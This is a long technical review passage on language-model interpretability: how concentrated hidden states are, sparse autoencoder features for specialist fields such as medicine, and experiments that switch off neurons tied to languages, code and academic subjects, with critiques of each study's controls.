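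The numbers give this account only limited support. The starting and final values are both close to the 0.28 expected of a randomly oriented vector. By this measure, the trained model's hidden states are about as dense as those of an untrained one, so density alone cannot be a sign of mastery. In the table, all three sets also become less concentrated at nearly the same rate. Between steps 1,500 and 2,500, Top-5% energy fell by 0.68 points for the training facts and by 0.73 for the short-rule facts, although accuracy on the latter hardly improved. Jin and colleagues didn't test familiarity directly by varying how often each fact appears in the training data.

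*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found a different sequence in full-scale pretraining. The representations of OLMo and Pythia models first collapsed onto a few directions, then expanded, and then contracted again. Performance on question answering continued to improve during the final contraction. The paper also uses the name "effective rank", but for a measure that counts the directions in which the hidden states of many inputs vary and that doesn't change under rotation. The two measures can disagree completely. If each input activates one of four coordinates, every hidden state is as concentrated as possible, yet the collection varies along several directions. The later contraction in real models therefore neither contradicts nor confirms the later spreading in the small ones.

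Measures of this kind can also reflect how a model was trained more than what it knows. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small models and calculated the effective rank of the matrix that turns the final hidden state into scores for tokens. The effective rank didn't reliably predict performance, and it depended strongly on batch size and weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero.

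### What the theory assumes

Jin and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for the two phases. They model the hidden state hᵢ of training example i with the equation

rate of change of hᵢ = −(average of Kᵢₖ gₖ over all examples k) − λhᵢ + rᵢ

Here gₖ is the gradient of the loss on example k, Kᵢₖ is the influence of learning example k on example i, λ is the strength of weight decay, and rᵢ contains everything else. The equation holds exactly if only the last linear layers are trained, but it is an assumption for a full transformer.

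The first of the theorem's two parts assumes limits on the influences, the output weights and the remainder. Under these assumptions, the average absolute value of the coordinates falls early in training whenever it is above a certain threshold, because weight decay shrinks the hidden states.

The second part shows that the average absolute value rises throughout a later stretch of training, but this result needs many more assumptions. Some examples must remain hard for the whole stretch, each with one wrong answer scoring well above the other wrong ones. The hidden states of these examples must already point, in a suitable sense, from that wrong answer towards the right one. The remaining examples must be easy and interact only weakly with the hard ones, and the average absolute value must start low enough.

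The average absolute value can fall without the hidden state becoming more concentrated. Halving every entry of the vector with one 3 and nine 1s lowers its average absolute value from 1.2 to 0.6 but leaves its Top-10% energy at 0.5. In the equation, weight decay shrinks all coordinates by the same factor, so by itself it changes none of the three measures in the experiments. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the average absolute value depends on scale and use it only as a complementary measure in the experiments, but the theorem is about that quantity alone.

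The training experiment also used no weight decay, so the mechanism in the first part could not have caused the early concentration there. In the second part, the increase comes from examples that remain hard, and the theorem describes only an average over all examples. It therefore doesn't show that mastered inputs become denser than unfamiliar ones. Jin and colleagues point out that it also doesn't guarantee that the second phase will follow the first.

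### Other explanations for the pattern

A few unusually large coordinates could produce much of the effect. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, 2025) looked for last-layer coordinates that take extreme values on at least half of all inputs. They found 12 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 38 out of 5,120 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Setting those 38 to zero cut the Qwen model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.9 to 32.2 per cent, whereas zeroing 38 random ones barely changed it.

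In five of the eight models, these coordinates promoted common tokens such as "the" and the comma, whether or not such tokens fitted the context. For example, when Pythia-12B correctly predicted "States", these coordinates still promoted "the", but the other coordinates outweighed them.

This suggests a simple way that difficulty could increase concentration. Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate of 10 and 99 coordinates of 1. The large coordinate accounts for 100/199, or about 50 per cent, of the squared length. If the model has less evidence for a particular answer and the other coordinates shrink to 0.7, that share rises to 67 per cent, although the large coordinate hasn't changed. Most of the outliers that Macocco and colleagues found were not outliers in earlier layers, which fits with Jin and colleagues seeing a clear effect only near the end of the model. It is unknown whether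 this is the actual cause. Removing the outlier coordinates before calculating Top-k energy would test it, but Jin and colleagues do not report that control.

Output uncertainty is a related possible explanation. If harder questions make the model less certain of the next token, its last hidden state has to change, regardless of what the model knows about the subject. In the knowledge-graph experiment, the hardest facts were those with several correct answers, so uncertainty and unfamiliarity are hard to separate.

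In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) estimated how many of a model's internal connections are needed to approximate its full output. In ten models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, more uncertain predictions needed more connections, with an average correlation of 0.22, and so did predictions of rarer words. This counts against the idea that a model simply uses fewer of its resources on difficult material. However, the number of connections needed is a different kind of sparsity from the concentration of hidden states, and a concentrated final vector can still result from widely distributed computation. In *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity*, Ren and Liu (2025) measured a third kind, the share of feed-forward neurons that are active, and found that it was lower in larger models and fell in sudden steps during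 training.

Prompt length is a problem for two of the four tests, because extra options and background text both make the prompt longer. The false-statement test avoids this by changing only a word or two. But in that test the model must answer "True" or "False", so the correct answer differs between the two conditions, and the hidden state just before "False" may be more concentrated for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

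A smaller experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B gives better evidence that length is not the whole explanation. The prompts asked for the colour of a mango's flesh after different opening text. Top-5% energy averaged 0.57 after a true sentence about the colour of bananas, 0.60 after a false one, and 0.76 after a single unrelated word such as "Promotion", so hidden states were most concentrated for the shortest prompts. The effective ranks reported with these results are too high to be compatible with the energies under the paper's definitions, so the energies are the safer guide. An unrelated word makes the prompt unusual but hardly makes the question more difficult. The result therefore gives some support for a link between concentration and unfamiliar input, though the input here is unfamiliar in form and not in subject.

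### What this means for specialised fields

In an appendix, Jin and colleagues report results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately for each of the 14 MMLU-Pro disciplines. Adding wrong options increased concentration in nearly all of them, so the overall result doesn't come from just a few subjects. The level of concentration varied between subjects, but they don't analyse why. Differences in question length, answer format or the model's certainty could all contribute, so the levels can't be used to rank subjects by how well the model knows them.

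Difficulty is also different from specialisation. A question about a common drug may be specialised but easy for a model trained on thousands of pages about it, while a long multiplication may be difficult but require no specialist knowledge. To test whether concentration is related to medical knowledge, researchers could compare questions about common and rare drugs, matched for wording, length and the model's certainty. If questions about rare drugs still produced more concentrated states after the outlier coordinates were removed, the familiarity account would have much better support.

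Even that result would be weak evidence about whether the model represents medicine and law differently, because none of the three measures records which coordinates are large. Suppose the medical and legal states each have one entry of 3 and nine of 1. Both have a Top-10% energy of 0.5, whether or not the 3 is in the same position in both.

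## Features found by sparse autoencoders

The individual coordinates of a hidden state seldom mean anything, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the vector as a few active features from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Many of these features match something a person can name, such as infectious mononucleosis or computer code. Researchers can then look for the features that belong to a field, check whether they lie close together, and change them to see what happens. The results depend partly on the autoencoder, because a different design, training text or random starting point produces a different dictionary.

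### From a hidden state to labelled features

An autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. For a hidden state h, it computes

feature activations z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

reconstruction ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder gives every feature a score, and the function σ sets most of the scores to zero. Designs differ mainly in this sparsity rule. The oldest uses a ReLU and penalises the total size of the activations. TopK keeps only the k highest scores. JumpReLU zeroes any score below a threshold, which it learns separately for each feature. The decoder then multiplies each remaining activation by the direction of its feature and adds up the results. The language model stays frozen while the autoencoder learns to minimise

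loss = squared distance between h and ĥ + λ × sparsity penalty

A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

This training does not label the features. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, labelled them with a common automatic method. For each feature, they collected passages that activated it to different degrees, marked the tokens where it was most active and listed the output tokens that its direction promotes. A language model used this material to write a short explanation, such as "taste sensations". They tested the explanation by having a model use it to predict which other passages would activate the feature.

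A good score on this test shows that the label predicts when the feature is active, but doesn't show what the language model uses the feature for. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier work that got plausible labels from autoencoders trained on transformers that had random parameters and so had learned nothing.

### Why a feature can belong to one field when no neuron does

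In the two-neuron example, medical questions set the neurons to (5, 4) and legal questions set them to (4, 5), so describing either kind of question takes both neurons. A dictionary with one direction along (5, 4) and another along (4, 5) needs only one active feature per question, at a strength of 6.4, so a sparsity rule favours it. Each feature then responds to one field, although both neurons respond to both. This is how SAEs are meant to undo superposition. They can also have many more features than the hidden state has coordinates, which leaves room for more specific features.

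In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared features with neurons, using "neuron" for any coordinate of an internal vector. Features scored higher on a measure of how easily one can tell units and their combinations apart. But features lose part of the vector, which neurons reproduce perfectly by definition. Hu and colleagues tested dictionaries of features from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. On Wikipedia text, the larger dictionaries explained only 71 to 76 per cent of the variance, and the part they miss could contain specialist knowledge.

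### Regions of features that fire together

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, asked whether features that are active in the same documents also point in similar directions. They used a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, with 41 active on an average token. They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features fired in each block. For every pair of features, they calculated the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no data:

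φ = (both × neither − only first × only second) / √(first active × first inactive × second active × second inactive)

Each term is a number of blocks. Suppose two features each fire in 10 of 100 blocks. If they fire together in 8, φ is (8 × 88 − 2 × 2) / 900 = 0.78. If they fire together in just one, the number expected by chance, φ is 0.

They then sorted the features into groups, which they call lobes, using these coefficients but not the features' directions. When they sorted the features into two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

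Their null hypothesis was that features that fire together are spread evenly through the space of directions. To test this, they regrouped the features by the cosine between their directions and measured how much this grouping overlapped with the one based on firing together. The overlap was 954 standard deviations above the mean for shuffled labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the mean for random directions.

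These figures rule out chance, but with 16,000 features they are a poor measure of the pattern's strength. The lobes also correspond more to the kind of text than to the field of knowledge. Code and mathematical notation differ from prose in their tokens, and scientific papers fall mostly into one lobe whatever their subject.

This result conflicts with that of Elhage and colleagues, whose small networks used perpendicular directions for features that occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues offer an explanation in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). They listed which of 10,000 common words appeared in each stretch of Wikipedia text and trained a small autoencoder to compress the lists. With only 200 dimensions, words with related meanings clustered together. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them.

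"December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so if their directions overlap, the presence of one raises the reading for the other, usually correctly. This interference helps the network. The overlap also allows smaller weights, so weight decay encourages it. If language models overlap related words in the same way, terms for drugs, doses and symptoms would point in similar directions, contrary to what the simpler theory predicts.

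Some of the arrangement of features in a dictionary, including the distances between them, may come from the autoencoder's design. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, trained several autoencoder designs on the same model, Pythia-160M. Designs with tighter constraints pushed features that fire together towards right angles, whereas looser ones let them overlap.

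Features that fire together do not always point in similar directions. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined models trained on gene activity in single cells. It found clear groups of features that fire together, but the features' directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0007, and were hardly closer within groups than between them.

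In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch for continuous concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. The model represents years, colours and temperatures along curves or curved surfaces, and SAEs split each curve or surface among many features. For years, some features responded to the decade and others to the final digit, so the latter fired once every ten years. Bhalla and colleagues also took three features each for colours, days and temperature and tried to sort them back into those groups. Statistics on which features fire together separated the groups well, but the cosine similarity between the features' directions did not.

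This limits what researchers can infer from distances on a small scale, but it doesn't contradict the evidence for lobes, which contain thousands of features. It also affects how researchers count specialist features. If a model represents the severity of a disease as a curve, a dictionary may contain a dozen features for it, none of which represents severity as a whole.

### Dictionaries trained on one field

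A general dictionary is likely to miss rare specialist concepts because its training minimises the average error over all tokens. Suppose one feature would reduce the squared error by 1 on one token in a hundred, and another would reduce it by 10 on one token in a million. The first lowers the average error by 0.01 and the second by only 0.00001, so training favours the first when the dictionary has room for only one. O'Neill and colleagues cite the example of Claude 3 Sonnet, which could list every London borough even though a dictionary of 34 million features covered only about 60 per cent of them. The absence of a specialist feature is therefore weak evidence that the language model lacks the concept.

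One remedy is to train the dictionary on text from the field. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used a small sample of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from a general web corpus, then continued training a general dictionary for Gemma-2b on that text. The resulting dictionary had features for a much larger share of rare physics terms than one that had continued training on the whole corpus.

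The choice of training text affected the dictionary's performance. A dictionary trained on passages retrieved by matching words did reasonably well on physics papers but poorly on physics questions and instructions. Retrieving passages by similarity of meaning worked better on both. Repeated training on the original sample also improved results on papers and worsened them on instructions, so a dictionary can learn a field's usual format along with its concepts.

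O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries for layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of text, all of it medical. These explained 15 to 20 per cent more variance than the general Gemma Scope dictionaries, and the model's predictions worsened less when the reconstruction replaced the hidden state. A linear function of the hidden state also predicted the remaining error less well for the medical dictionaries than for the general ones, which suggests that the medical dictionaries missed fewer linear features.

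The medical dictionary had features for infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and hair cells in the ear. Examples from the general dictionary included features for the word "often", forms of "get" and the articles "a" and "an". The labels predicted when each feature was active about equally well in both sets of examples, with F1 scores above 0.9, so the sets differ in subject matter rather than in how clear the features are.

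A dictionary trained on medical text should reconstruct such text better than a general one, so the improvement doesn't show that the model represents medicine separately from other subjects. About 94 per cent of the training examples came from one collection of entrance exam questions, which makes it hard to separate the effects of medical content from those of exam style. One feature is labelled "lapse" and fires on both prolapse of a heart valve and prolapse of the uterus. It could represent a body part slipping out of place or just a string of letters. Testing it on "relapse" would help distinguish these possibilities.

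In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) left the general dictionary unchanged and trained a second dictionary of 1,024 features to predict the first one's errors on a particular kind of text. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs. The table shows the share of variance explained in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Text | Qwen, general dictionary | Qwen, with added features | Llama, general dictionary | Llama, with added features |
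|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.657 | 0.713 |
| United Nations debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.756 |

The added features were almost inactive outside their own field. On general text, adding the chemistry features to the Qwen dictionary raised the number of active features per token from 50 to 51 and lowered the share of variance explained from 0.719 to 0.717. Retraining the whole dictionary on United Nations debates, instead of adding features, raised its score on the debates to 0.850 but reduced its score on general text to 0.515.

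The results for Russian show why such gaps shouldn't count as facts about a domain. The general dictionary for Qwen did much worse on Russian than on general text, while the one for Llama did almost as well on Russian. The two cases use different language models and different dictionaries, so either could explain the difference.

### Dictionaries from different training runs

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and the same text don't learn the same set of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only the random seed that sets the starting weights. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. They conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to break up the model's activation space,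 but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement in a smaller case. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature recurred in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. Most features recurred in nearly all of them, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between.

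Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to surface form. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatically generated explanations, compared with 11 per cent for stable features.

However, the unstable features together covered much the same subspace in every run, so they are not simply noise. For example, if hidden states are spread evenly round a circle, one run might place three features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300. Each feature is then 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the other run, a cosine of 0.5, so none counts as recurring, although both dictionaries describe the same circle. Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that curved concepts explain part of the instability.

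A single feature for a rare disease is therefore weak evidence until it turns up in several runs. The unstable features in GPT-2 fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Specialist features also fire rarely, so they may be among the less stable ones, but Gerasimov and colleagues didn't sort features by subject.

### Vocabulary or clinical meaning

A feature that fires only on medical text may be responding only to medical words. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out using 8,617 hospital discharge notes. Medical coders had already given each note a diagnosis code, so the study did not need automatic labels. The codes fall into 17 chapters, such as circulatory and respiratory disease, so the study tests divisions within medicine.

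For each chapter, one sparse autoencoder feature separated its notes from the rest better than any other. These features reached an AUROC of 80 to 92 at their best layer in five Qwen-based models, and 70 to 90 in six Gemma models. Linear probes on the whole hidden state reached 90 to 93 in ten of the eleven models, so a single feature often contained much of the information a probe could use.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues then took the ten best features for each chapter and counted how many fired on other texts. In the Qwen-based models, 2.0 to 2.7 fired on the bare name of a diagnosis, 0.3 to 0.6 on notes from a neighbouring chapter, and almost none on sentences about geography, sport or food. They conclude that the features respond to the clinical situation and not to its vocabulary. But ten features that each responded to one symptom, drug or procedure would give the same result, because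 a discharge note is far longer than the name of a diagnosis and notes from a neighbouring chapter use different words. A comparison with a word-count classifier would be a stronger test.

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* separates form from meaning more directly by writing the same content in several ways, such as an equation in symbols, in words and in a sentence. The paper identified specialist features for each version in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 9B, then calculated the share that two versions had in common. The average was only 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.18 in Gemma, and about a third of the pairs shared none. Across all features, however, activations were more similar for texts on the same topic than for texts on different topics. The test set was small, but the results suggest that the most specialised features follow notation and style, while information about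 the topic is spread over many others.

### Steering and removing domain features

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested whether models respond to changes in these features. For each chapter, they combined the features that distinguish its notes into one direction. They asked a model to choose the right chapter for a note from 17 lettered options and added the correct chapter's direction to the final token's hidden state. In the Qwen-based models, the probability of the correct letter rose by 0.04 to 0.08, and random directions of the same size had much less effect. When three models wrote their own diagnoses, steering of this kind produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct answers per hundred notes.

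They conclude that all eleven models use these directions, but the evidence from Gemma is weak. The gains in the six Gemma models were between 0.001 and 0.02, and for two of them the confidence interval included zero. In one medical version of Gemma, random directions did slightly better. The method also requires knowing the correct chapter in advance. A gain shows that later layers can respond to the direction, but not that the model's knowledge of heart disease is located there.

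The effect of steering depended strongly on the layer. In Qwen3-8B-Base, steering changed the probability by 0.283 in the most responsive layers but by only 0.022 in others where the chapter was just as easy to decode. Steering can therefore have little effect on the answer even in a layer where the field is decodable.

Removing features gives better evidence that a model needs them. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) provides the clearest numbers, for tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. Removing nine features cut accuracy on one such task from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6 per cent on average. Removal lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder design.

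*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found that 3 to 5 per cent of features were selective for spatial problems, and that only 12 to 18 per cent overlapped between types of spatial problem. Some of that separation could come from differences between the layers' dictionaries, if the types were compared at different layers.

An experiment of this kind on academic subjects would also need to control for selectivity that comes from the encoder, which is not part of the language model. In the two-neuron example, the encoder activates the medical feature only on medical questions, so removing that feature would leave legal questions unaffected even though the model uses both neurons for both fields. Switching off either neuron would affect questions in both fields.

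## What happens when neurons tied to a domain are switched off

Switching off neurons is the most direct test of whether they are causally selective. Three studies from 2026 ran this test on academic subjects, kinds of reasoning and professional exams. One reports no dedicated neurons for subjects, while the other two report distinct neurons for different kinds of task. Much of the disagreement may come from how the researchers chose neurons, defined domains and scored answers. Languages are a useful comparison because several groups have found neurons that respond mainly to one language.

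### The damage matrix and its controls

A researcher first ranks all neurons by their link to each domain, using one set of texts. The next step is to switch off the top neurons for domain A, often between 0.1 and 2 per cent of the total, and test the model on new material from every domain. Each entry of the damage matrix is then

net damage to B = loss on B without A's neurons − loss on B without equally many random neurons

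Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of medical questions and 65 per cent of legal ones correctly. With its 1,000 top medical neurons switched off, it scores 50 per cent in medicine and 60 per cent in law. With 1,000 random neurons switched off instead, it scores 66 and 62 per cent. Subtracting the random-neuron drop from the medical-neuron drop leaves 16 points in medicine (20 − 4) and 2 in law (5 − 3), so the medical neurons are selective.

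The random set shows how much harm comes from switching off that many neurons, but it usually matches the chosen neurons only in number. Top-ranked neurons may be more active than random ones or lie in more sensitive layers, in which case switching them off would do more harm in every domain. Comparing entries within a row helps with this problem, because they all come from switching off the same neurons.

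Researchers rank neurons either by activation (how strongly a neuron responds to a domain) or by attribution score (an estimate of how much it contributes to the answer). The two rankings can differ. If a neuron responds equally to medical and legal questions but later layers use its output only for medical ones, switching it off harms only the medical answers. Another neuron may respond only to medical text and have no effect on any answer.

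### Neurons for languages

The usual method for finding language neurons comes from Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*. They measured how often each neuron is active on text in each language, rescaled these frequencies to add up to 1, and calculated their entropy, which is low when a few languages account for most of the activity. For example, a neuron active on 60 per cent of Chinese tokens and 5 per cent of tokens in each of six other languages has an entropy of 1.23, while one equally active in all seven has an entropy of 1.95. They kept the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy, provided each was active often enough in at least one language. According to *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies the method to programming languages, the results depend heavily on these thresholds.

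Setting one language's neurons to zero mainly worsened the model's predictions of text in that language. The effect on written answers was less selective. GPT-4 graded Llama 2 70B's answers on a scale from 1 to 10. Switching off the Chinese neurons lowered the score for Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, while switching off random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. But switching off the French neurons lowered the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29, nearly as far as switching off the Spanish neurons did (2.01). About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the characters the two languages share.

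Most of these neurons were near the input and output of Llama 2 70B. Its second layer had about 7,000 and its last four layers had more than 1,000 each, while layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each. This suggests that many of them help convert a language's tokens into a shared representation and back.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested what such neurons respond to by writing Hindi and other languages in Latin letters, keeping the words and sentences the same. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between the neurons for the Latin version and those for the original script was typically below 0.3, where 1 means identical sets. Shuffling the words changed the set of neurons much less, and the overlap often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. Many "language neurons" therefore seem to respond to particular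 tokens more than to grammar. English texts on medicine and law share a script and most of their common words, so the same mechanism would produce far fewer neurons for academic fields.

In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) questioned whether a model needs the neurons that are selected by their activation. They compared the entropy method with an attribution method, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons. For each language, they chose neurons whose scores were small on most inputs and very large on a few. The table shows some of their results, in per cent, for Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice tests.

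| Neurons switched off | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Vietnamese, chosen by activation | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| Vietnamese, chosen by attribution | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Random, Vietnamese control | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |
| Chinese, chosen by activation | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| Chinese, chosen by attribution | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
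| Random, Chinese control | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

Switching off the neurons chosen by activation made almost no difference. Switching off those chosen by attribution lowered scores more, but the effect was not very selective. Removing the Vietnamese set lowered the Vietnamese score by 14.9 points and the English score by 10.6, and removing the Chinese set lowered the Chinese score less than removing random neurons did. All three tests offer four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent, and the model's Chinese and Vietnamese scores had little room to fall. Attribution clearly found neurons that were more important to this model, but it is less clear that they were more specific to a language.

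These results may differ from those of Tang and colleagues partly because the tests differ. A model must produce Vietnamese tokens to predict Vietnamese text, but only a letter to answer a multiple-choice question. This can't be the whole explanation, because switching off the activation-based sets also had little effect on free-form answers in Le and Li's experiments.

### Academic subjects compared with languages

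Armstrong and colleagues applied the same procedure to eight domains. Four were groups of academic subjects (quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science), and four were languages (English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code). They used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B.

They calculated each neuron's domain share from its absolute activation, averaged over all tokens. With four domains, if a is the average on the neuron's preferred domain and b is the average over the other three, then

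share = a / (a + 3b)

The 60 per cent threshold is strict. A neuron with no preference has a share of 25 per cent, and to exceed 60 per cent a neuron must respond more than 4.5 times as strongly to its preferred category as to the average of the others. For subjects, 99 per cent of neurons had a share of no more than 38.8 per cent, which means they responded at most 1.9 times as strongly to their preferred subject as to the average of the others. No neuron passed the threshold for a subject, whereas between 0.65 and 1.14 per cent did for languages and code, depending on the model.

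Averaging over all tokens makes it hard for a subject neuron to pass. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on the name of a drug and 1 on every other token. In a medical question of 50 tokens with one drug name, its average is 1.18. If its average in each of the other three domains is 1, medicine accounts for only 28 per cent of the total across the four domains, even if the model can't answer the question without that neuron. A neuron for Chinese can be active on nearly every token of a Chinese text, so averaging hardly weakens its signal.

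The researchers switched off the 2 per cent of neurons with the highest share for a domain, about 4,600 to 9,200 neurons in each model. They excluded the 0.1 per cent of neurons that were most active overall, since removing those would disrupt every domain. Switching off language or code neurons damaged almost only the matching domain. The model's loss in that domain rose by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats in the three models, after subtracting the effect of switching off random neurons, and the average change elsewhere was at most 0.06. An increase of 3.37 nats means that the probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 29 on (geometric) average. Switching off Mistral's Chinese neurons had the largest effect, raising loss by 8.58 nats on Chinese text and 0.013 on English.

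A small share of the neurons caused most of the damage. Switching off 0.5 per cent of Mistral's neurons (2,293 of 458,752) raised the loss on Chinese text by 6.09 nats. Across domains and models, switching off 2 per cent of neurons caused, on average, 72 per cent of the greatest damage observed with larger sets.

Armstrong and colleagues describe the matrices for subjects as flat, but their figures show a moderate preference for the matching subject. Switching off a subject's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 12.1 to 18.1 points in that subject and 3.1 to 7.6 points in the others, again after subtracting the effect of switching off random neurons. Armstrong and colleagues state that the drop in the matching subject is at most 2.4 times the drop in the others in any model, but the model that lost an average of 3.1 points in the others must have lost at least 12.1 in the matching subject,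 a ratio of at least 3.9. Switching off the neurons for elementary science lowered accuracy in all four groups, so these neurons seem to be generally important. No neuron met the 60 per cent criterion for being dedicated to a subject, but the sets were still partly selective.

The contrast with languages is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the two halves of the study use different measures. Loss on text can rise without limit, whereas accuracy on four-option questions falls only to about 25 per cent, the score from guessing, and can't show any damage beyond that. Measuring loss on ordinary medical and legal text would have made the two halves comparable.

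The small overlap between the chosen sets adds little evidence. Spanish and Chinese had the largest overlap of any pair of languages, 0.0029 in Mistral, and most pairs of subjects stayed below 0.002. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.01. The selection rule produces much of this separation, because a neuron with an unusually high share for one domain has less left for the others.

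Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast between languages and subjects to a division of the training text at the level of tokens, and the findings about scripts fit this explanation. But the study compared only two groupings and didn't vary the training data. A better test would train models on the same facts while varying how much vocabulary the fields share.

They also tested whether language and code neurons matter for mathematics, using 150 word problems from GSM8K. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

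| Neurons switched off | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Switching off the code neurons lowered scores by 16 to 24 points more than switching off random ones. With 150 problems, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, and there was only one random set per model, but the effect is large and appears in all three models. In Llama, switching off the English neurons also lowered the score by 13.3 points, and switching off the Chinese neurons lowered it by 10.0. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that Llama saw more Chinese mathematics in training, but they give no data on the training text.

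The result does not establish that mathematical reasoning takes place in code neurons. To solve a GSM8K problem, the model has to write out steps with digits, symbols and a clear structure, all of which are common in code. With the code neurons switched off, it might reason correctly but fail to write the solution.

### Choosing neurons with minimal pairs

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a different method. Neuroscientists have found that partly separate networks in the human brain support language, formal reasoning, reasoning about the physical world and reasoning about other people. The study tested whether language models have a similar division, using 46 tasks:

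- 8 on language, such as choosing "stand" or "stands" after a subject
- 20 on formal reasoning, covering arithmetic, logic and short computer programs
- 9 on physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats or sinks
- 9 on social reasoning, such as how someone feels after winning a competition

The questions came in minimal pairs, which are two versions of a question with a small difference that changes the answer. For example, the answer to "132 − 129 =" is 3, and the answer to "130 − 129 =" is 1. The vasoconstrictor and bronchoconstrictor questions are another such pair.

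Activation patching would measure a neuron's contribution exactly. It runs the model on the first version, replaces the neuron's activation with its value from the second version, and records how far the output moves from one answer to the other. Doing this separately for more than a million neurons is very expensive, so Han and colleagues used a quick estimate called attribution patching:

attribution = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient

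The gradient is the rate at which the original answer's score, relative to the alternative's, changes with the neuron's activation. If the activation is 3 in one version and 1 in the other, and the gradient is 0.2, the neuron contributes an estimated 0.4 to the difference between the answers. One backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons. The study measured this only at the last token before the answer and summed the results over each task's examples.

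Subtracting one version from the other removes whatever they have in common. A neuron that only prepares the model to write a number has about the same activation in both versions, so its attribution is close to zero. Neurons that only recognise arithmetic should cancel out for the same reason. The method is therefore much better than average activation for finding the source of an answer.

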